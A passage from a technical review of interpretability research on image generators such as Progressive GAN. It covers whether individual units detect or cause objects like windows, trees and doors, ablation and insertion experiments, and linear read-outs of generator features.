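Unit 314 is not a detector by the first premise of Gale and colleagues' argument. If 8.03 is its best threshold, its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 43.6% at every threshold, so at least one of them is always 21.8% or higher. It is more exact to call it "a unit that predicts large windows with moderate accuracy", which leaves open whether the unit helps to draw them.

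### Units that are active when an object is missing

All of these standards test for high activation when the object is present, but a unit can also carry information about an object by being *less* active when the object is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

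To respond to the absence of a concept, a neuron needs only a negative weight from a unit that is active on the concept and some other input that keeps the neuron active the rest of the time. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to recognize images without a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" developed a positive connection from the channel for red and blue pixels and a negative connection from the channel for green.

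To look for the same effect in ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the output, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch of the kind that activated the unit least. The top images cannot show what suppresses a unit, because they don't contain it.

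An older variant of dissection can label a unit "not window" if its active region falls outside windows. Hesse and colleagues tested such labels and found that the matching patches lowered activation no more than random patches did, so a unit can be inactive where an object appears without the object suppressing it.

A unit's inactivity can predict an object's presence as well as its activity can. Suppose a kitchen unit is active in 20% of kitchens with large windows and 80% of those without. Its informedness is −0.6, so it fails as a window detector, and dissection might label it "cabinet". But predicting a window whenever the unit is *inactive* gives an informedness of 0.6, slightly better than unit 314's 0.564.

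Progressive GAN may have such units, and some of their signal could be in negative activations. The peak activation and the top 1% of pixels capture only the high end. Hesse and colleagues tested classifiers and suggest image generators as future work. Their definition would need adapting because a generator has no input image to add a window to. A simple first step would be to test every layer5 unit on the 1,600 kitchens with the prediction rule in both directions.

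## Whether matching units cause the object to appear

A unit can match windows without contributing to them, like the imagined unit that shapes only curtains. Every unit in layer5 and every window in the finished picture depend on the same 512 random numbers, so a unit and a window can vary together because the early layers influence both. Testing whether a unit contributes to a window requires changing that unit while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged.

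Generators are unusually good subjects for such an experiment because researchers can run the same random vector twice and change a few activations in the second run. They can then compare the two pictures pixel by pixel and attribute any difference to the change. In a medical trial, researchers have to compare groups of patients because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

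### Forcing units off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues divide a layer's output into the activations of a chosen set of units $U$ at chosen positions $P$, written $\mathbf{r}_{U,P}$, and all the other activations, $\mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}$. They then compare three pictures:

$$\mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{r}_{U,P},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{(original)}$$

$$\mathbf{x}_a = f(\mathbf{0},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{(ablation)}$$

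$$\mathbf{x}_i = f(\mathbf{k},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{(insertion)}$$

Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, and insertion sets them to high values $\mathbf{k}$. For doors, $\mathbf{k}$ contains each unit's average activation over the grid cells where the picture shows a door, with more weight on cells that the door covers more fully.

The average causal effect (ACE) of the set $U$ on an object class $c$ is the difference between the two altered pictures, averaged over random vectors and positions:

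$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_a)],$$

where $s_c$ is the reference segmenter's verdict on whether class $c$ is present at $P$. To compare rare objects with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide by the average presence of the object in unaltered pictures.

The original picture does not appear in the formula, but adding and subtracting it splits the effect into two parts:

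$$\delta_{U \to c} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x})]}_{\text{gained by insertion}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_a)]}_{\text{lost by ablation}}.$$

Suppose windows cover 5% of the tested positions in the original pictures, 9% after insertion and 2% after ablation. The ACE is 7 percentage points, of which insertion accounts for 4 and ablation for 3. Another set of units could reach the same 7 points through insertion alone. Those units could produce windows, but the generator's existing windows would not depend on them. The ACE is the same in both cases, so it helps to know which part a study measured. For window removal, Bau and colleagues report only the ablation part, as the share of window pixels that disappear.

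### Choosing 20 units out of 512

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for the set with the largest effect. A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20, far too many to test. Instead, they gave every unit $u$ a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and let an optimizer adjust all the weights at once. The weights define partial versions of the two interventions:

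$$\mathbf{x}'_a = f\big((1-\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \odot \mathbf{r}_P,\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{elsewhere}}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = f\big(\boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot \mathbf{k} + (1-\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \odot \mathbf{r}_P,\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{elsewhere}}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit's activation is multiplied by that unit's own weight. With $\alpha_u = 0.3$, the partial ablation lowers a unit's activation by 30%, and the partial insertion moves it 30% of the way to its high value. The optimizer looks for

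$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}^* = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \left(-\delta_{\boldsymbol{\alpha} \to c} + \lambda \lVert\boldsymbol{\alpha}\rVert_2\right),$$

so it rewards a large causal effect and penalizes large weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search starts from the dissection scores:

$$\alpha_u = \frac{\text{IoU}_{u,c}}{\max_v \text{IoU}_{v,c}}.$$

The unit that overlaps best with the object starts with a weight of 1, and the others start lower. At each step, the optimizer samples new images and positions. Half of the positions show the object, and the other half don't but would if every unit in the layer took its high value there. Without this selection, a search for door units would mostly sample sky and grass, where doors never appear. At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest weights and set the remaining weights to zero.

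The researchers chose 20 units so that they could compare objects and generators on equal terms, not as an estimate of how many units a generator uses for windows. The L2 penalty can't provide that estimate either. It shrinks weights, but its pull weakens as a weight approaches zero, so units with a slight effect keep a small positive weight.

Intervening on units chosen for their effect also doesn't directly test whether units chosen for their overlap with the object cause it to appear. The search may move away from its starting point and end with units that match the object poorly. In 2020, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and intervened on the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object, which tests matching units more directly.

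### Removing windows

The first attempt to remove windows from a generator came three years before *GAN Dissection*. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN, an early convolutional design, in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained it on about three million bedroom photographs to make 64×64-pixel pictures, generated 150 bedrooms, and drew 52 boxes around windows by hand. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict whether a position was inside a box from the activations at that position in one of the later layers. They used positions inside the boxes as positive examples and random positions in the same pictures as negative ones.

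Radford and colleagues deleted all 200 feature maps with a positive weight, at every position. In newly generated bedrooms, the network mostly replaced windows with other objects.

The experiment shows that windows depend on at least some of those 200 feature maps, but it gives little indication of which ones. A feature map unrelated to windows still gets some weight in a fitted regression, and about half of such weights will be positive by chance. Many of the 200 were therefore probably irrelevant. Radford and colleagues also judged the result by eye and did not delete 200 other feature maps for comparison.

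*GAN Dissection* reduced the number of units to 20 and measured the result on 1,000 pictures. In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most window pixels, and other sets of 20 did the same for people and curtains. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues then repeated the window experiment in generators for five scene types, with a new set of 20 units for each. Conference rooms lost their windows most cleanly. In other scenes, the windows shrank, became fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms.

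If removing the 20 units turns a window into a painting, the generator still places a framed rectangle on the wall without them. The 20 units may then supply what distinguishes a window from a painting, such as daylight or glass, while other units supply the shape.

### Why bedroom windows are hard to remove

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the type of scene requires it. Chairs define a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so a generator trained on photographs of bedrooms might learn to always include windows.

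This has a plausible explanation. If nearly every bedroom had a window, layer4 would not need units that distinguish bedrooms with windows from those without. The later layers could add a window by default, through their fixed weights, unless something in layer4 prevented it. They would then still add a window when the window units were set to zero.

However, the premise about bedrooms looks weak. Even if a building code requires a bedroom to have a window, a photograph often shows only the side of the room without one. Radford and colleagues drew just 52 boxes on 150 generated bedrooms. If they marked every window, at least 98 of the bedrooms, or 65%, had none. Their generator, DCGAN, was trained on the same LSUN collection of bedroom photographs as Progressive GAN. They also show a series of pictures in which a bedroom without a window gradually turns into one with a giant window. Unless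 Progressive GAN differs greatly from DCGAN in this respect, it can generate bedrooms with or without windows.

Redundancy explains the same result without assuming that windows are compulsory. If 60 units contribute to bedroom windows, removing 20 leaves 40. This is a realistic number because the living-room generator has 65 sofa units in one layer. An object with that many units would be hard to remove by deleting only 20, even if it appeared in only half the rooms. The DCGAN result also fits this explanation, since bedroom windows mostly disappeared when Radford and colleagues deleted 200 feature maps. But the two networks are too different for this result to decide between the explanations, and deleting 200 feature maps might also stop a network from drawing windows by default.

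*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that ablation systematically misses causes when an effect has several, each sufficient on its own. Suppose that a window appears whenever unit A or unit B is active, and that both are active in the same half of the pictures. Ablating either unit alone removes no windows, because the other is still active. Windows disappear only when both are ablated. Insertion does reveal A's effect, because forcing A on adds a window to every picture that had none. A therefore has an ACE of 50 percentage points, all of it from insertion.

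The reverse happens if a window needs both units. Ablating either one removes the window, but inserting only one into a windowless picture does nothing. Reporting the ablation and insertion halves of the ACE separately would therefore help distinguish redundant units from units that work only together.

Ablating more window units could also help distinguish between the two explanations of the bedroom result. If the cause is redundancy, ablating 40, 80 or 160 window units should remove progressively more of the windows. If later layers add windows by default, many should remain even after all the window units are ablated. The test would need a comparison with equally large random sets of units, because removing many units of any kind eventually damages the picture.

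### Trees and the walls behind them

The clearest evidence that matching units affect their object comes from a generator of outdoor church scenes. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the units of layer4 by their IoU for trees and ablated them in increasingly large sets, which made the trees fewer and smaller. Ablating the top 20 units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures, while buildings stayed the same and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

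Since dissection alone selected these units, the result shows that overlap is a useful guide to which units cause trees to appear, at least for sets of 20. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to 20 random units, which the main text does not give. Almost half of the tree pixels remained. Some of these probably depend on lower-ranked units, and others may depend on units that dissection didn't match to trees.

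The new pictures showed walls and windows where a tree had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes parts of the scene it doesn't display, including parts of buildings hidden behind trees. If they are right, a window unit could be active where a tree hides a window, and this would count as a false alarm even though the unit was representing a window as usual.

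The generator could also have created the walls only after the ablation. Each later convolution combines neighboring cells, so the later layers might extend a visible wall into the gap, much as photo-editing software fills a hole. Pixelwise normalization could help, because it amplifies whatever weak building signal is left once the strong tree signal is gone.

One could decide between these accounts by checking whether layer4's building units are active in the unaltered run at the cells where the tree stands. If they are, the hidden wall was already part of the computation; if not, the later layers filled it in.

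### Doors and how later layers suppress them

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object where there was none. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues inserted 20 door units from layer4 at a single cell of the 8×8 grid in church scenes. New doors appeared on buildings, and each matched its building in size, orientation, material and style, although the inserted values were always the same. In some pictures, the insertion enlarged an existing door. At most positions, no door appeared.

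In 2020, they repeated the experiment with the 20 units that had the highest IoU for doors. They set each unit to the level it exceeds on only 1% of pixels and tested every position on an 8×8 grid in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky.

Activation of the door units affects whether a door appears at a position, provided that the surroundings are suitable. The rest of the layer determines what the door looks like. A window is a good place for a door because the units around it already represent a wall with an opening.

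To trace how an insertion at layer4 affects later layers, Bau and colleagues activated the door units at a sample of positions and measured how much each later channel changed relative to its average magnitude. The small change at layer4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. In layer14, the last layer before the color output, the effect was stronger near buildings than near trees and sky.

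In *On the Units of GANs*, a summary of the same research, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) describe later layers as vetoing a door that doesn't fit its context. "Veto" suggests active blocking, but they don't identify the mechanism, and a door may fail to appear for a simpler reason.

A unit in the next layer might add the signals for "door" and "wall" and subtract 12. On a building, a door signal of 8 and a wall signal of 7 give 3, and the door develops. In the sky, the same door signal with no wall gives −4, which the network's nonlinear step shrinks to −0.8. The door fails to develop there because it lacks support from a wall, not because anything blocks it. With active suppression, sky units would have negative weights to the next layer's door units and would cancel their input.

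Two further interventions would distinguish these mechanisms. If silencing the sky units at the same position lets the door appear, the sky units were suppressing it. If making the door appear also requires inserting wall units, the door lacked their support.

Either way, door units can be strongly active in layer4 when the finished picture has no door, so high activation there is not sufficient to produce one. This limits how well any threshold on layer4 units can predict doors. Forcing the units on does not show how often they are active without a door in normal generation, because the early layers may almost never activate door units in the sky.

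### Units that cause flaws

Ablation can also remove defects. In the ICLR version of *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in layer4 and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures had visible flaws. They ablated those units and compared the results with real photographs using FID, where lower is better. They also asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether the altered picture looked more realistic than the original. *On the Units of GANs* reports the same experiment with different figures.

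| | ICLR paper | *On the Units of GANs* |
|---|---|---|
| FID, original pictures | 43.16 | 52.87 |
| FID, 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 32.11 |
| FID, 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 52.27 |
| Preferred to the original, artifact units ablated | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Preferred to the original, random units ablated | 49.9% | 50.8% |

Neither version explains the difference, but FID falls by a similar proportion in both, 37% and 39%. This is the best-controlled intervention in the two papers because it includes a comparison with random units. Removing 20 arbitrary units had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which units are removed. Bau and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 pictures selected because the artifact units were highly active on them, so the generator's average picture would improve less.

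### Do the units encode the object?

These experiments seem to show that the ablated units encode the object, meaning that they carry the information that it should be there. The object disappears when the units are off and appears when they are on, while everything else in the layer stays the same and other objects in the picture hardly change.

The forced values did change the picture, since the rest of the layer was unchanged. But the conclusion is about what the units do without intervention, and it is often applied to each unit individually when the evidence is for a set of 20.

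#### Sets of 20 and single units

Ablating 20 units removes more than half of the trees, but this could happen if each unit contributes a little, or if four contribute a lot and the other 16 have no effect.

Later studies have intervened on single channels in generators, but they measured other effects. *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness* (2022) set individual channels to zero in a generator that makes pictures of a requested class, and measured how much a classifier's score for that class fell. The drops closely followed a score the study had already assigned to each channel. When the study zeroed groups of high-scoring channels, pictures lost essential features of the class, such as the stem of a mushroom. These results show that some channels matter more than others to a class, but a lower score for "mushroom" does not show that one object has disappeared from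 a scene.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, altered one channel at a time in face generators and mapped which pixels changed. Some channels mainly affected the eyes and mouth, and others the hair or the background. In a higher-resolution generator, however, they had to alter a cluster of channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable change. They suggest that single units may be too small a part of the network to have a meaning of their own.

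Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tried to give each unit its share of the credit. They deactivated many combinations of the 1,987 filters (another name for units) in a DCGAN trained on faces, and computed each filter's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\right].$$

Here $R$ is an order in which the $n$ filters are switched on, $S_i(R)$ is the set of filters that come before filter $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the output with only the given filters on. The value is the average change in the output when filter $i$ is added to the filters already on. Since $V$ is an image, this value is a map of the filter's contribution to every pixel. There are too many possible orders to average over them all, so Dixit and colleagues use a random sample.

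Shapley values partly solve the problem of redundancy. If either A or B is enough to produce a window, each gets a Shapley value of one half, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. Ablating them one at a time would give both zero. But A and B would also get one half each if each independently produced half of the window. Dixit and colleagues warn that individual contributions can't reveal redundancy, and that detecting it requires studying interactions between units.

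Dixit and colleagues also ablated clusters of filters with similar contributions. Without the "teeth" cluster, an open smile became a closed-lip smile. Without both the teeth and the eye clusters, a strange dark shape appeared around the eyes. They say that the network adapts to the loss of its teeth filters, but nothing in the network changes after training, so the closed lips are what the remaining filters compute. As with the windows that became paintings, the ablated units determined which of two plausible images appeared, and other units produced most of the mouth.

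Artifacts give the most direct evidence that one visual feature can depend on several units. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that ablating the 20 units with the highest artifact scores left some flaws, including a faulty texture in church pictures. The top 20 did not include all the units that shared the flaw. When they ablated 15 units selected by hand for that texture, it disappeared. Ablating more and more units was not a solution, because it also degraded trees and buildings.

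#### Unnatural values

Ablation and insertion may put the network into states that it never reaches by itself. Units in Progressive GAN can have negative activations, so setting a unit to zero does not necessarily turn it off. For example, if a window unit is usually at −0.5 where there is no window, setting it to zero makes it more active than it would normally be there.

Researchers who study language models have examined this problem in more detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled alternative, because every replacement value occurs naturally in another run of the network. The table shows how the main options apply to a window unit.

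| Replacement value | Effect on a window unit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removes the unit's signal | May differ from the unit's usual "no window" value |
| The unit's average | Removes variation between pictures | Keeps whatever all pictures have in common |
| The unit's value in another picture | Replaces one natural value with another | The other picture may also have a window |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with its average deletes only the information that varies across the examples. If nearly all bedrooms had windows, the average activation would itself indicate a window, and the ablation would remove very little. Resampling activations from windowless bedrooms avoids this problem.

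In their resampling experiments, Besserve and colleagues generated two pictures and copied the values of some channels from one run into the other. They call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced the result, and they prove that using natural values guarantees this when the changed and unchanged channels depend on different random inputs. The proof doesn't cover Progressive GAN, because every unit in its first layer receives all 512 random numbers, but the result could still be faithful.

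Activation values that are natural individually can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider two activations that always stay within a circle of radius $r$. One run gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center, about 41% farther out than the circle's edge. Grant and colleagues show that such departures are bound to occur for nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the axes. Some are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and can produce the expected result in the wrong way.

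An inserted door could be an example of this. Each of the 20 values in *GAN Dissection* is an average from real door positions, but the combination may never occur in a single cell whose neighbors show plain wall. The generator might then produce the inserted door through a different mechanism from the one that produces doors without intervention.

Some interventions succeed only because they cause unusual activity in later units, and how often this happens seems to depend on the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for such cases in language models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they made up at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they made up about 30% for one method on a subject–verb agreement task. The distance between forced and natural activations was a poor way to identify them. In a generator, it would make more sense to compare activity in the later layers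 for inserted doors and for doors the generator made by itself. If the same units were active in both, the insertion probably worked through the generator's normal mechanism.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the interventions on Progressive GAN are not too disruptive. Ablating 20 random units left FID unchanged, and the churches without trees still looked realistic. Larger interventions are riskier. Tousi and colleagues, whose standard setting is a fifth of the units, found that random ablation raised the FID of flawed church pictures from 46.95 to 53.43. They therefore prefer to scale artifact units down instead of setting them to zero. Doing this over several layers in turn lowered the FID of the same pictures to 23.96, close to the 22.37 of pictures without flaws.

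Setting activations to zero is safer when they are usually off anyway. In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) linked flaws to activations that are positive in at most 30% of pictures, and set them to zero whenever they were positive. In StyleGAN2, zeroing these activations in three early layers lowered FID from 48.9 to 29.6, whereas ablating random activations in the same layers raised it to 178.0.

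#### The segmenter as judge

The 53.3% figure is based on pixels that the segmenter labels as tree. If ablation turned a tree into a green blur that the segmenter no longer labeled as tree, those pixels would count as removed. The search for causal units also optimizes the segmenter's output, so it could favor units that change this output over units that change what a person would see.

Constant segmentation errors do less harm because they affect the pictures both before and after the intervention. Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels, and the segmenter correctly labels 90% of tree pixels but also labels 1% of all other pixels as tree. It then labels 9.9% of the pixels as tree. If ablation removes 60% of the actual tree pixels, that figure falls to 4.56%, a drop of 54%, so the segmenter understates the effect. The harmful errors are those the intervention causes by making the pictures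 less like the photographs used to train the segmenter.

Tousi and colleagues had a related problem with a classifier they trained to recognize flawed pictures. They used the regions it relied on to find the units responsible, but in some faces the correction removed a pair of glasses and left the flaw in the background. They suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features. Bau and colleagues collected human ratings for the artifact units. Such ratings would also be a useful check on the window, tree and door results, because a person comparing the pictures would notice a change like the missing glasses.

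## Whether an object is carried by one unit or by many

Ablating 20 tree units left almost half of the tree pixels in place, so a generator does not necessarily draw an object with one unit, or even with 20. Whether a unit represents only one object is a separate question from whether an object depends on only one unit. In the living-room generator, 65 units in one layer match sofas. Even if each were active only on sofas, the layer would still have no single sofa unit. Conversely, windows and lamps could each depend on only one unit in a layer, and it could be the same unit.

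Progressive GAN seems to have some units without a clear theme. Tousi and colleagues looked at the 20 images, out of 20,000, that most activated each unit of a church generator. Some units had an obvious theme, but they found it hard to define a theme for others. Such a unit may represent several things, or one thing that people have no word for.

### Disentanglement and completeness

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a score for each property. Disentanglement is high if each unit matters for only one object, and completeness is high if each object relies on only one unit. Both scores start from a model that predicts the objects from the units. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of unit $i$ for predicting object $j$, scaled so that the importances for each object add up to 1. Let $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$ be the share of unit $i$'s importance that goes to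 object $j$. With $K$ objects and $L$ units, the scores are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}.$$

Each sum is 0 when all the importance falls in one place and −1 when it is spread evenly, so both scores run from 0 to 1. A layer's disentanglement is the average of $D_i$ over its units, with more weight on the more important ones. Its completeness is the unweighted average of $C_j$ over the objects.

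The table applies the scores to an invented layer of four units. A picture can contain a window, a lamp, both or neither.

| How the four units represent the two objects | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for windows, one for lamps, two unused | 1 | 1 |
| Two units only for windows, two only for lamps | 1 | 0.5 |
| One unit that gains 8 for a window and 4 for a lamp, three unused | 0 | 1 |
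| All four units used equally for both objects | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, suppose a window adds 1 to all four units, while a lamp adds 1 to the first two units and subtracts 1 from the other two. No threshold on a single unit detects windows reliably. The first unit has the same value for a window alone as for a lamp alone, and the third has the same value for both objects as for neither. But the average of the four units is 1 with a window and 0 without one, because the lamp's contributions cancel. A weighted sum therefore detects every window, even though the layer has the worst possible score on both measures. Eastwood and colleagues make the same point about linearly mixed data.

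### A weighted sum at every pixel

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested how well weighted sums find objects in real generators. They enlarge the feature maps of all internal layers to the size of the picture and stack them. Each pixel then has a long list of numbers, one from every unit in the generator. In a StyleGAN2 that makes bedrooms, the list has 5,376 numbers. The linear read-out has one weight for each unit and class, and it assigns each pixel to the class with the highest weighted sum:

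$$S_k(p) = \sum_u T_{k,u}\,X_u(p), \qquad \text{class}(p) = \arg\max_k S_k(p).$$

Here $X_u(p)$ is the enlarged activation of unit $u$ at pixel $p$, and $T_{k,u}$ is the weight of that unit for class $k$. With 16 classes, the StyleGAN2 read-out has 86,016 weights.

To fit the weights, Xu and Zheng generated 51,200 pictures and labeled them with DeepLabV3, a segmentation model. They measured the IoU between the read-out's predictions and DeepLabV3's labels on 10,000 new pictures. For comparison, they trained two nonlinear read-outs on the same data. The first passes each layer's feature maps through three convolutions, with nonlinear steps in between, before adding up the results. The second starts from the early layers and refines its result as the resolution increases. If these models had done much better than the weighted sum, that would have shown that the feature maps contain information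 about objects in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

For windows, the differences are small.

| Bedroom generator | Window IoU, linear read-out | First nonlinear read-out | Second nonlinear read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 37.1% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| StyleGAN | 56.8% | 58.3% | 55.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | 76.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |

In a preliminary run with all of DeepLabV3's 150 classes, the gap for StyleGAN2 was 0.8 points instead of 0.1, so its exact size depends on training details. Progressive GAN's score of 37.1% is low, but the nonlinear models barely improve on it, so the restriction to weighted sums is probably not the main cause. DeepLabV3 may label windows less consistently in Progressive GAN's pictures, which would limit the score of every read-out.

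The nonlinear models also benefit from convolutions that combine neighboring positions, an advantage unrelated to nonlinearity. This makes the linear read-out's performance more impressive. But the second nonlinear model, though more complex, did worse than the linear one in two of the three generators. Its design or training probably held it back, and a better nonlinear model might widen the gap between nonlinear and linear models.

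Some objects are harder to find with a linear read-out than windows are. In the StyleGAN bedrooms, the IoU for light fixtures is 11.0% with the linear read-out and 24.1% with the first nonlinear one, and for lamps it is 42.4% and 49.4%. Averaged over classes, the linear read-out's score is within 3.5% of the best nonlinear score in most generators, and 7.8% below it in the StyleGAN bedrooms. These averages exclude classes for which no read-out reached an IoU above 10%. Xu and Zheng used this rule to remove objects that the generators do not produce, but it would also remove an object that is present but hard to find.

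Having more units probably helps too. Eastwood and colleagues measure explicitness, which is high if a simple predictor does almost as well as the best one. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a list of numbers and reconstruct it, on pictures with seven known factors of variation. Explicitness was 0.71 when the list had seven numbers and 0.93 when it had 500. Stacking thousands of units at each pixel gives a linear read-out the same advantage.

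### Directions and clusters

The weights for one class form a vector, which is a direction in a space with one axis per unit. Doubling all the activations at a pixel doubles every class's score but doesn't change which class scores highest, so the read-out depends only on the proportions between the units. The points it labels as windows therefore form a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone is convex because adding the activations of two window pixels gives another point that the read-out labels as a window. By contrast, a fixed threshold on one unit, such as 8.03 for unit 314, depends on the activation's size. A perfect window unit would be an axis that alone separates window pixels from all others.

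Xu and Zheng also looked for a simpler structure, in which each class's pixels cluster around a center. They took 3,000 faces from a StyleGAN, scaled each pixel's list of activations to length 1 and averaged the lists for each class. Assigning new pixels to the nearest average gave segmentations that looked reasonable by eye.

*Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022) compared the two methods on three face generators, and its measurements are less favorable to this idea.

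| Face generator | Mean IoU, linear read-out | Mean IoU, nearest class center |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 82.7% | 49.6% |
| StyleGAN | 73.8% | 46.6% |
| Progressive GAN | 69.3% | 41.8% |

Flat boundaries separate the classes well, but the classes are not compact groups around their centers. For instance, a class can be long and thin, so some of its pixels are closer to a neighboring class's center than to their own.

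Clustering can still recover some objects without any labels. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, applied k-means, a standard method that groups points around centers, to the activations in a 32×32 layer of StyleGAN. In bedrooms, the clusters corresponded to beds, pillows and windows. People chose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results, so this was not fully automatic, but nobody told the method what a window is. Collins and colleagues then measured how much each channel $c$ contributes to a cluster $k$:

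$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2\,U_{n,k,h,w}.$$

Here $A$ is the channel's activation at one position of picture $n$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $U$ is 1 if that position belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of pictures, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. To transfer an object's appearance from one picture to another, Collins and colleagues start with the channel that contributes most and add others until the total effect on the rest of the picture reaches a limit. The method did not always copy windows faithfully.

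Xu and colleagues improved on k-means by using linear separability to form clusters. Their method starts with many small clusters and trains a linear classifier to separate each one from the rest. It merges the cluster that is hardest to separate with the one its classifier confuses it with most, and repeats. On Progressive GAN faces, the resulting 26 clusters matched the true classes with a mean IoU of 29.0%, against 17.4% for k-means. The linear read-out reached 69.3% with labels, so the directions for object classes exist in Progressive GAN but are hard to find without labels.

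Xu and colleagues also tried a stricter test that is closer to object detection. In Xu and Zheng's read-out, the window score only has to be higher than the scores of the other classes on windows, whereas a detector's window score must be above a fixed level on windows and below it everywhere else. With separate yes-or-no classifiers, the mean IoU fell from 31.1% to 27.7% for Progressive GAN bedrooms and from 45.2% to 43.5% for StyleGAN2 bedrooms. Weighted sums still work as detectors, but they are somewhat less accurate.

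### Learning from one labeled picture

Xu and Zheng also fitted the read-out with very few labeled pictures, repeating each experiment five times with different pictures. The table gives the average IoU over all classes for the StyleGAN2 bedrooms.

| Labeled pictures | Mean IoU | Share of the full result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 36.5% | 68% |
| 8 | 38.6% | 72% |
| 16 | 42.2% | 78% |
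| 51,200 | 53.9% | 100% |

One picture can be enough to fit 5,376 weights per class because it has 65,536 labeled pixels. The pixels are not independent, and the weights could easily have fitted quirks of that one bedroom. Since they also work in thousands of other bedrooms, the activations for an object must point in a similar direction from one picture to the next. The result for one picture may even understate this consistency, because the read-out cannot learn about ceiling fans from a bedroom without one.

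A read-out with thousands of weights might also succeed through its own flexibility. To control for this in diffusion models, *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) fitted linear read-outs to real features and to random noise with the same number of channels. After 30 training steps, the real features gave a mean IoU of about 0.36 to 0.65, while noise stayed near 0.08, although this test used the same sample for fitting and scoring. Linear read-outs of diffusion models can also segment objects in photographs, so linear readability is not specific to GANs. *CleanDIFT* (2024) does this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, although with the model's ordinary features the quality depends heavily on how much noise the model receives.

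Another experiment indicates that the read-out tracks what is actually in the picture. Xu and Zheng chose a layout, specifying where objects such as a bed and a window should go, and searched for a random vector that made the read-out match it. If the read-out depended on irrelevant patterns, the search could have found a match without moving the objects. They then used the segmentation model to compare the generated bedrooms with the layout. Agreement was 21.7% when a read-out fitted to eight labeled pictures guided the search, and 17.3% when the segmentation model itself did. Both figures are low, but the read-out did better even though the segmentation model was also used to measure agreement.

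### Why a good read-out does not settle the question

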